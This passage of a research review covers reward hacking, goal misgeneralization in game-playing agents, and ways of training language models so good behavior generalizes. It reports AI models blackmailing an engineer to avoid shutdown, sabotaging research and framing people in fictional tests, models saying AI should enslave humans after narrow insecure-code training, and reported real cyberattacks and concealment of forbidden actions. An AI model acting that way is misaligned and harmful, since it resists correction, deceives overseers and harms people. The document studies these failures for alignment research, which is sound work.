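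A weak judge can also apply a specific criterion too coarsely. In the medical experiment with a weaker judge, the share of newly credited criteria that all the stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Across all the experiments, 29% of such mistakes came from matching at the wrong level of specificity. For example, the judge accepted a related concept or checked only whether the answer discussed the right topic, even though the written criterion was more specific.

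### Agreement with labels and behavior under optimization

Most tests of reward models measure how often they agree with existing labels. Agreement can be a poor guide to what a policy learns from a reward model, as when accurate reward models led the robot arms to behave badly. Yang and colleagues trained policies on each of their mathematics reward models, which allows a direct comparison. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier methods that also change the representation. InfoRM compresses the embedding into a single list, without a second list for the details it removes.

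| Reward model | Correct choices between solutions, new datasets | Problems the trained policy solved, new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 80.0% |
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

Accuracy differed by less than one point among the standard model, GoalRM and InfoRM, but the policies trained on them differed by almost 39 points. The policy trained on InfoRM increasingly wrote incomplete solutions without a final answer in the required format, while its predicted reward stayed high. Results on the existing pairs of solutions did little to predict this failure.

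The tests of the other two methods were less demanding. For Crome, the researchers generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and had the reward model pick one. With 32 candidates, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice on 45% of prompts and RRM's on 22%, with ties on the rest. This kind of selection can expose errors in unusual answers, but the policy does not change, so it cannot learn to produce more of them. Ye and colleagues tested PRISM by selecting from eight answers, and separately by training policies on pairs of answers it had ranked. Those policies won more comparisons than policies from the competing reward models.

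Tests of trained policies also depend on judges, usually other language models. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges compared science answers without a rubric. Excluding ties, one judge preferred the untrained model's answers about 1% of the time, and the other judge preferred them about 90% of the time. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model, so the evidence that training did harm is stronger there.

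Skalnes and colleagues developed a way to test a rubric as a target without training a policy. They took a model's answers to 105 medical questions, made the smallest edits needed to satisfy a rubric written by another language model, and scored the edited answers on the physicians' rubric. With rubrics from one model, scores on the physicians' rubric did not improve, and with rubrics from a stronger model they improved slightly. However, edits that made answers fail the generated rubrics lowered those scores substantially. All the generated rubrics scored moderately well on standard measures of agreement, which did not reveal this difference. A developer could reasonably use such a rubric to detect when answers get worse, but training a model to satisfy it might not make the answers better.

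## Experiments in which agents pursue the wrong goal

The rubrics that made medical answers worse left out things that doctors care about, so the reward was part of the problem. An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct throughout training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this goal misgeneralization. In a new environment, the agent keeps its skills but earns little reward, because it appears to use them to pursue a different goal.

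### Telling a wrong goal from other failures

Low reward can also result from incompetence. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that has to visit colored spheres in the right order. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near one spot, which is a failure of skill. In another test it moved competently around the obstacles but visited the spheres in the wrong order, which is goal misgeneralization. Their definition also requires that the agent could achieve the intended goal in the new setting after a little extra training, but not that the network explicitly represent a goal.

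An agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly by the reward it was trained on, whereas a wrongly specified reward gives high scores to behavior the designers didn't want. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for each piece of trash it picks up may earn a high reward by tipping out the bin and starting again. The two problems can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes it badly.

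To make "competent" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare the explanation that an agent was heading for a particular square with the explanation that it was responding in a fixed way to whatever was in front of it. They tested this on paths they had constructed in a 20 × 20 grid. A path leading straight to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while a path of mostly random moves had about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so the video-game experiments rely on observing the agents' behavior.

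### Coins, cheese, lines and keys

Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and typically trained on 100,000 levels.

In the coin game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end. It still picked up some coins on the way, so the researchers also measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. The trained agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than an agent would miss an invisible one, which suggests that seeing the coin had a slight effect.

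A second game replaced the coin with a piece of cheese in a maze. Agents that had always found the cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

In another version of the maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position gave no clue to the goal. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, so the agent had to choose between the shape and the color of its original goal. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. The training reward did not distinguish between seeking lines and seeking yellow things, so whether this counts as a mistake depends on which the designers wanted.

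In the last game, the agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

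### Surplus shields and a misleading guide

Shah and colleagues add a case in which the agent's own success changes its situation. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which each destroy one monster on contact. One agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth having. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples.

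The agent with the colored spheres trained with a partner that sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order, and it learned to follow that partner. Shah and colleagues then substituted a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

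The researchers designed the monster game to produce a failure, whereas the guide case occurred in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. Shah and colleagues caution that they built many of their examples deliberately, so the examples provide little evidence of how common such failures are.

### Which distinction went missing

The table sorts the six cases by the distinction that the intended goal required.

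| Case | Distinction needed | What the agent seemed to pursue | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Coin or no coin | The right-hand end | Wrong choice between equally coarse features |
| Cheese | Cheese or no cheese | The upper right corner | Wrong choice between equally coarse features |
| Yellow line | Line or another shape, if lines were the goal | Yellow things | Wrong choice between equally coarse features |
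| Guide | Reliable or unreliable partner | Any partner's route | Merged states that training never separated |
| Keys | Useful or surplus key | Any key | Means valued as an end |
| Shields | Monsters present or gone | Any shield | Means valued as an end |

The experiment with the guide is the clearest case of too little detail. The rule "follow the partner" treats good and bad partners alike, and the agent needed a finer rule that also took account of its recent rewards. In the coin and cheese games, as in the table of coins, walls and backgrounds, extra detail would not have been enough, because an agent that kept both features would still have had no data on what to do when they appeared separately.

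Valuing a means as an end is a less obvious merging error. In a level with 3 keys and 10 chests, every key opens a chest, so an objective that gives each key the same value is correct. With 10 keys and 3 chests, that objective overvalues seven keys. To avoid this, the agent would have to represent how many chests remain for each key, but that number didn't matter in the training levels.

### What behavior leaves open

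These diagnoses are partly guesses, because several goals can explain the same behavior. An agent that ignores the coin and runs to the end may have the goal of moving right or of reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went through it and kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

The same system contained a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each state and guides the policy's training. The critic's values were highest for states just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The system had therefore learned two different wrong goals, "move right" in the policy and "reach the wall" in the critic, so a designer who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behavior.

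Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internals of one of the cheese networks. During its training, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 × 5 area at the upper right of the maze. In about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the network reached the cheese about 71% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82% accuracy, and it was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was nearby.

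About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers that the network computes from the image) tracked the location of the cheese. To check that these channels mattered, the researchers replaced their values with those from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising a single one of that layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent toward a chosen part of the maze.

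This network distinguished between mazes with the cheese in different positions but sometimes went to the corner anyway, so at least part of the failure came from how it used that distinction. The finding may not extend to agents that always found the cheese in the exact corner, because a 5 × 5 area already separates the two goals a little.

The apparent preference for color over shape was also less simple than it seemed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a smaller maze. A screen image consists of separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using only the green channel. In that channel, a red line on a black background looks the same as empty floor, so such an agent would go to the yellow gem because it cannot see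 the line, not because it prefers yellow.

The results partly support this account. When the test line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line over the gem. Given a red line and a green line on a black background, the agents split roughly evenly, and their preference between the two explained 56% of the variation in how often they chose the gem over the red line. Background textures and the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels, also affected the agents' choices. Of 512 agents that were trained on a white line and differed only in their seed, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, so a single trained agent is weak evidence about what a training method teaches.

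### More varied training

If the agents failed because training never separated two features, then training on levels that separate them should help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and raising that percentage reduced it further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere in a level. Longer episodes also corrected the shield agent. When episodes lasted 100 steps, it saw enough situations without monsters to learn to stop seeking shields once the monsters were gone.

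The coin result is informative about representation because the network's design and input stayed the same. The network could evidently distinguish coins from walls all along, and a small number of levels with the coin in a different position were enough to train it to do so. Variety alone was not enough, since the original 100,000 levels differed in almost everything except the coin's position.

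The cheese agents needed a larger change in training. Langosco and colleagues widened the area where the cheese could appear, and the agents kept heading for the corner until the area was quite large. One possible reason is that the corner is still close to the cheese in most of these mazes, so it remains a useful proxy.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, changed the reward but not the training mazes. They paused training, let the agent run in mazes with cheese in random places, and had the language model GPT-4 Turbo judge which runs were better. They trained a reward model on these judgments, and the agent then finished its training in the original mazes with the new reward. This improved performance for seven sizes of the area where the cheese could appear, but not when the cheese was always in the exact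 corner. The diagnosis predicts this failure, because in those mazes even a perfect reward for cheese would also reward going to the corner.

### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

Designers may not know which levels would separate the intended goal from a proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proposes finding these levels using the agent's regret, which is how far its reward falls short of the best possible reward in each level. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still lose a substantial amount of true reward.

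Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed mix of levels, and in practice it stops at a policy within some small margin ε of the best. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if α is no larger than ε, some policy that perfectly pursues the proxy is within this margin. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, always going to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. With a margin of 0.02, training may stop at this policy. If the cheese is later always elsewhere and the agent loses 0.8 in each such maze, its average loss rises from 0.008 to 0.8.

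Minimax regret training adds an adversary that picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to keep that regret small. If the agent always went to the corner, the adversary would pick only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the agent's regret would be 0.8, far outside the margin. According to the second theorem, any policy within ε of the minimax solution loses at most ε of true reward, on average, under any later mix of the same levels. This guarantee holds only if the agent can observe which level it is in, the adversary can reach the distinguishing levels, and the reward is correct in them.

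In three grid worlds, Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random sampling of levels with two approximations of the adversary. One, prioritized level replay, stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels.

| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels at which random sampling worked |
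|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels, and some succeeded with fewer. The agents' observations were the same under all methods, so the improvement came from the choice of levels.

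The practical methods fell short of the theorem in two ways. Level replay can store only levels that have already come up, so it fails when distinguishing levels are extremely rare or absent. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes to levels never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With such changes allowed, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original mix had no distinguishing levels.

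The other difficulty was estimating regret, because the best possible reward is usually unknown. The methods instead used the highest reward the agent had ever obtained in each level. Suppose a level has three chests, and the agent has never opened more than one because it spends its time on keys. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 2 chests. The adversary then misses the most important levels. In the world of keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than random sampling. With exact regret computed by a separate program, it succeeded in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

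### Keeping several candidate goals

Minimax regret relies on a correct reward in the levels that separate the goals. Concept extrapolation is meant for new situations in which the system has no reward to guide it. The system forms several candidate goals that all fit its training data, then looks for evidence or asks a person in order to choose among them.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong explained the idea in an AXRP podcast interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Suppose a system learns from pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". When it later sees a smiling face with the word "sad" on it, it should form two candidates, one based on the face and one on the word.

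The number of possible candidates is a problem, because a picture contains far more than two features. In Armstrong's example, a system must distinguish an image of one zero above another from an image of two ones. It could use the top digit, the bottom digit, or a single curve of either. New images, even unlabeled ones, can narrow down the candidates and help determine how fine-grained they should be. If some show a zero above a one, the useful candidates are the top digit and the bottom digit. If the new images instead mix halves of digits, finer candidates become relevant.

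In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) on the coin game. An agent trained on levels with the coin at the end, then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward. The algorithm used the images the agent collected to produce two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two. A person also looked at one example of success under each candidate and chose the coin reward, and another agent trained on that reward for 100,000 steps in the new levels.

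| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mix of moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

In one level, the standard agent jumped against the end wall indefinitely while the ACE agent turned back for the coin, so at least some of the improvement came from a change of goal. But the standard agent, unlike the ACE agent, had no practice in the new levels, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from practice. Even the best agent missed more than a quarter of the coins. The person's choice helps only if the intended goal is among the candidates.

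The algorithm was proprietary when the coin results appeared, and no independent group seems to have repeated the test. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) develops the approach further by learning sets of concepts that agree on the training data and disagree on new unlabeled inputs, but it shares several authors with the coin test.

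### Detail, data and salience

Most of these results fit a rival explanation in which the level of detail matters little. On this view, the training data determine which goals are possible, and the network then favors whichever features it learns most easily.

Brown and Young provide the most systematic evidence in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular color and shape in mazes, some in one stage and others in two stages with different objects. They then offered each agent a choice between the objects in 276 pairs, many of them new. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often, so the preferences were fairly consistent even though training had never required the agents to choose.

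Shape usually influenced these choices more than color, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem. Crosses were especially salient and black was the least salient feature. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first. If the two objects shared a feature, agents were slower to value the second object's new features.

Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of more salient features faster. In a simple version of their model, each feature's value increases in proportion to the square of its salience. Suppose shape is twice as salient as color, and training on a red cross gives it a value of 5. The shape then accounts for 4 and the color for 1. If the agent were offered a black cross and a red ring, it would choose the cross about 95% of the time when it reached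 either. Each object shares one feature with the red cross, so this preference is due entirely to the difference in salience.

A model of this type, fitted only to agents with one stage of training, also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so the order seems to explain only a small part of the variation. Each agent had only one random seed. This is a real limitation, because seeds made a large difference in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, but patterns across 108 agents depend less on any single seed.

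For the coin, cheese and color experiments, the rival explanation is largely right. The same network learned the correct goal when trained on slightly different game levels, and the cheese network kept the distinction that it sometimes failed to act on. But salience can't explain every result, because an agent can't favor a feature that is missing from its input. In the original color maze, the game shrank each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent saw it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. Whenever the line disappeared, the agent received the same input for a floor with a line as for a floor without one. The preference for the gem persisted after they removed this difference in how often the two objects disappeared, so lost detail was not the main cause there. Measuring the separate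 effect of detail would require varying it while holding the data and the network constant, which none of these experiments did.

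## Training language models on examples, rules and principles

The maze agents learned their goals only from rewards, but developers can give a language model the same lesson at several levels of generality. To teach an assistant not to blackmail anyone, for example, they can train it on conversations in which an assistant passes up the chance to do so, on a rule against threats, on a principle such as doing what is best for humanity, or on an explanation of why blackmail is wrong. All four cover blackmail but differ in which other situations they cover.

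### One principle against a list

An early comparison from Anthropic, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), used an AI system instead of people to judge which answers were harmful. This feedback model read a written principle and picked whichever of two answers fit it better. The researchers then trained a reward model, which they called a preference model, on these choices.

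The specific principles targeted five traits: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, a tendency to seek risk, and insistence on having an identity. The researchers wrote four principles for each trait and showed the feedback model one at random with each pair of answers. In the general version, they told the model only to choose what is best for humanity.

The researchers tested the preference models on multiple-choice questions, each with one harmless and one risky answer. One question asked whether the assistant would say that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals. Each model's score was the share of questions on which it favored the harmless answer. The researchers also trained an assistant on the general principle and used crowdworkers' judgments to compare it with one trained on an ordinary constitution aimed at conventional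 harms such as toxic or illegal advice.

| Test | Specific principles | "Best for humanity" |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model's choices on the targeted traits (specific principles written for those traits) | Better | Slightly worse |
| Assistant's helpfulness and harmlessness (ordinary constitution) | Slightly better | Almost as good |
| Assistant's stated desire for power and similar traits (ordinary constitution) | Worse | Better |

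The specific principles did better on the problems they named, but the general principle did better on problems that the ordinary constitution had not targeted. Kundu and colleagues concluded that both kinds are useful, since detailed principles still give finer control over particular harms. They tested the five traits by looking at what models say, and they do not assume that a model wants power because it says so.

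A short principle can still give a fine-grained objective, because the feedback model has to draw distinctions that the principle leaves out when it applies "best for humanity" to a pair of answers. Only the largest models generalized well from the short principle, although the wording was the same for all. Kundu and colleagues consider this reliance on the feedback model a serious drawback, because it leaves important moral questions to a system whose reasoning people cannot inspect.

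### Rules and judgment

Anthropic's later constitution for its models, *Claude's Constitution*, relies mainly on general guidance but also presents the case for specific rules. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that clear rules make a model's behavior more predictable and violations easier to identify, do not depend on the model's good sense, and make it harder to talk the model into behaving badly. But situations often arise that a rule's writers did not foresee, and following the rule rigidly can then defeat its purpose.

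One of the constitution's examples is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. An auditor could check compliance by searching for the recommendation. But the rule treats a person in crisis the same as one who already sees a therapist and wants to talk about a parent's death. If the two need different answers, this is a merging error. An instruction to act in the person's interest lets the model separate the cases, but the auditor then has to decide what each person's interest was.

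Askell and colleagues give two reasons for preferring judgment. The first is that Claude is highly capable, so they want to trust it as people trust experienced professionals. Kundu and colleagues' results suggest that this reason would be weaker for a small model. The second is that unexplained rules tend to generalize worse than judgment combined with a few well-understood rules. They believe that training even a narrow behavior often changes a model's broader understanding of what it is. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help even when this does not serve the person might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs.

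The constitution still keeps some rules. Askell and colleagues favor them when mistakes would be very costly, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. They list a few hard constraints, things Claude should never do, and try to explain the reasons for them. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* adds that specific guidelines often contain context the model does not have by default. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the constitution's broad principles as coming with definitions, examples and ranked priorities that make them more concrete. Because the constitution mixes levels of generality, its effects are not evidence of what general principles would do alone.

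Courts have long worked with a similar mixture of examples, rules and principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a trained model with a judge who has statutes and earlier decisions. Applying a rule to many different cases gradually makes its meaning more specific. When several rules fit the earlier decisions equally well, the judge has to choose among them by considering justice, policy or principle.

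Caputo also cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who gave two reasons why rules for the future are hard to make. Lawmakers do not know which situations will arise, and they have not fully settled what they want. More training data or a better representation can help with the first problem. To solve the second, people have to decide what they want, as when a factory owner and a museum want different things from the same gear.

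### What reasons add to examples

Researchers who try to recover principles from people's preferences also have to choose among rules that fit the same cases. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a user who wrote a sentence with two nonsense words, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asked the user to rephrase in English. The other was longer, named the two unclear words, and asked for context. The annotator preferred the longer answer.

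A model could learn from this choice alone that people want more detail. But the annotator wrote that the longer answer was more open and accommodating, while the request for English seemed dismissive. A model that learned to give more detail would act differently from one that learned to be accommodating whenever a short answer is kind or a long one is rude. Adding the reason helps in the same way as adding a second, better chosen example, because it rules out an explanation that the first example allows.

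Bell and colleagues built a system that turns such reasons into principles. A language model rewrites each reason as a general statement, an algorithm groups similar statements, and the model summarizes each group. The level of detail depends partly on the grouping. Requiring too many groups keeps near-duplicates separate, and requiring too few combines unrelated principles, so the researchers set a similarity threshold instead of a fixed number of groups.

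The researchers found that reasons attached to particular answers are not enough, because people rarely comment on problems that a model already avoids. Annotators wrote mostly about directness and correct answers. When a separate survey asked people which values AI should follow, safety, fairness and tone came up much more often. They therefore added general principles from the survey, and participants preferred the combined constitution to one inferred from choices alone. Models trained on the two constitutions differed little on benchmarks, although the one trained on the combined constitution emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more.

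### Training on dilemmas and on advice

The most detailed recent evidence about reasons comes from an attempt to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds emails about the engineer's affair that it could use for blackmail. In others, it has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of different training data on Claude Sonnet 4, averaging results across three such tests.

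They first tried training the model on dilemmas like those in the tests. They generated tens of thousands of these scenarios and, for the first training set, filtered the resulting conversations to about 10,000 in which the assistant declined to do anything unethical. For the second set, they added instructions to the prompt that encouraged honesty, transparency and respect for rules, then removed those instructions before training. The assistant declined in both sets, but it discussed its ethical obligations more often in the second.

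In a third set, the user, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight and asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. The table gives the size of each set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
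| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Assistant declines in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant declines and gives ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Assistant advises users on their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The second and third rows are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of actions and reasons. The situations were of the same kind and the assistant declined in all of them, but adding reasons cut misbehavior to about a fifth of the level achieved with refusals alone. The reasons appeared in the visible answer, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning step. The added instructions may also have improved the answers in other ways, so the reasons may not account for the whole difference.

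The researchers drafted each conversation in the advice data in several steps. In the last step, Claude compared the answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, only slightly below the original model's. Compared with the full process, leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, within the margin of error. Almost all of the benefit therefore depended on what the advice said, not just on asking a model to advise others.

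### Why a better test score was not enough

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved test scores but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of problems. In an older version of these audits, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, better than even the model trained on 85 million tokens of dilemmas.

A likely explanation is that the dilemmas had too much in common. Each gave the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. A model could score well on the tests by learning to avoid wrongdoing in general, or by learning only to decline in this kind of situation. The advice data differ from the tests in both format and the role of the AI, so a model that had learned only to recognize that situation would have gained little from them. Improvement on a test unlike the training data is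 therefore better evidence that the model has learned something general.

Kutasov and colleagues also point out that training on the test makes the remaining problems harder to find. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the artificial dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison supports the explanation but doesn't isolate the cause.

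### Documents, stories and variety

The researchers also taught the constitution's content through documents that resembled the text a language model learns from before it becomes an assistant. Some discussed how Claude behaves and why, while others were stories about AI systems that act well. In separate experiments, training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

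Stories can include a character's thoughts, so they can teach reasons along with actions. They are also more specific and richer than a principle because they show particular people and events. Many of these stories emphasized psychological skills such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether this emphasis was necessary, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

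Models learned the facts in the constitution less well when the researchers converted the documents into questions and answers with the same content. The difference between formats was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Comparing principles with examples can therefore be misleading if the principles come as documents and the examples as conversations.

Varying the training situations helped even when the desired behavior stayed the same. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers added more complex background instructions and descriptions of software tools to harmful user requests. The assistant never needed the tools, but its scores on the dilemma tests improved somewhat faster than with the plain requests. As with the coins in the video game, separating an irrelevant feature of the training situations from the desired behavior seems to have helped the behavior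 carry over to new situations.

The benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that targeted harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect these methods to prevent cheating if other training tasks reward it. Their experiments mostly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. A model that scored zero on the dilemma tests could still misbehave in ways the tests do not cover.

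### How often good behavior spreads

Seven months later, Anthropic's own *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was less encouraging. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

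The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues were looking for methods that generalize, and several of their attempts failed, including the plain refusals and the advice without the final rewrite. Lindsey describes what usually happens across a company's training, but this is a general judgment, not a measured rate. Success with one carefully edited set of advice shows that broad improvement is possible, but it is little evidence of how often an ordinary training set will achieve it.

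Training aimed at a specific failure can also carry over to new tests of that failure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that targeted training can teach a model more than how to pass one test. But a model that becomes more honest in many settings after honesty training generalizes less far than one that becomes less willing to sabotage research after learning to give good advice.

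Choosing examples by their visible behavior is also unreliable. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini model acquired from training conversations, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in the fictional test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with ones written by a different model removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. The remaining conversations evidently still taught the traits, in ways the researchers could not fully identify. This may help explain why conversations in which the assistant always declined had so little effect on Claude, since a filter on actions leaves other features of the answers unchanged.

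### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow way sometimes makes it behave badly in other ways that its trainers didn't intend. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

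In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant's code was equally insecure, but training on these examples did not make the model broadly misaligned. The reason for an action can therefore affect what a model learns from it, even when the action is the same. Kutasov and colleagues found a related effect when they placed an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved answers during training. This reduced misbehavior more than training on the answers alone.

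Later experiments produced similar results with other methods. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in a specific domain, such as cybersecurity, and found that this could also cause misalignment elsewhere. A developer who relaxes one rule could therefore weaken others, even if their wording stays the same.

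These findings support Askell and colleagues' claim that narrow training can have broad effects, but they do not show that general principles are safer. The spread is harmful because it crosses a boundary that people consider important. The same tendency could have been useful if the training examples had been about honesty.

### Which solution training favors

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to behave badly in general, because the training examples are consistent with both. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared these solutions in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*.

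Ordinary training produced the general solution. To obtain the narrow one, they added a penalty for changing the model's behavior in other domains:

total loss = loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and original models' answers to questions outside medicine, and the weight λ sets how much this divergence counts. With the penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well. The network could therefore represent the boundary between medicine and other subjects, but ordinary training did not make the network use it.

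The researchers then measured the efficiency and stability of each solution. Efficiency is how well a solution fits the medical examples relative to the size of the change it makes to the model. For example, if a general change of size 2 reduces the loss to 1.0 and a narrow change must have size 3 to do the same, the general change is more efficient. To measure stability, the researchers added random noise to each solution and recorded how quickly the loss rose. The general solution was better on both measures. Training proceeds in small, noisy steps, so it is more likely to find and keep a solution that needs only a small change and tolerates noise.

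The general solution here is also coarser in the strict sense, at least in how it treats questions, because it merges medical questions with all the others, which the narrow solution keeps separate. Keeping them separate takes additional work, and training on the medical examples doesn't reward it. Adding the penalty gives the model a reason to keep the distinction, much as adding a few levels with the coin away from the wall did for the agents in the video game.

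Training does not always favor the most general lesson. Training Claude on plain refusals in fictional dilemmas barely changed it, even in dilemmas of the same type. One possible reason is that Claude already declined most of the time, so the examples required little change of any kind. Insecure code and dangerous medical advice are unlike what an assistant normally writes, so learning to produce them requires a larger change. Neither group tested this explanation.

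### Challenges to the general solution

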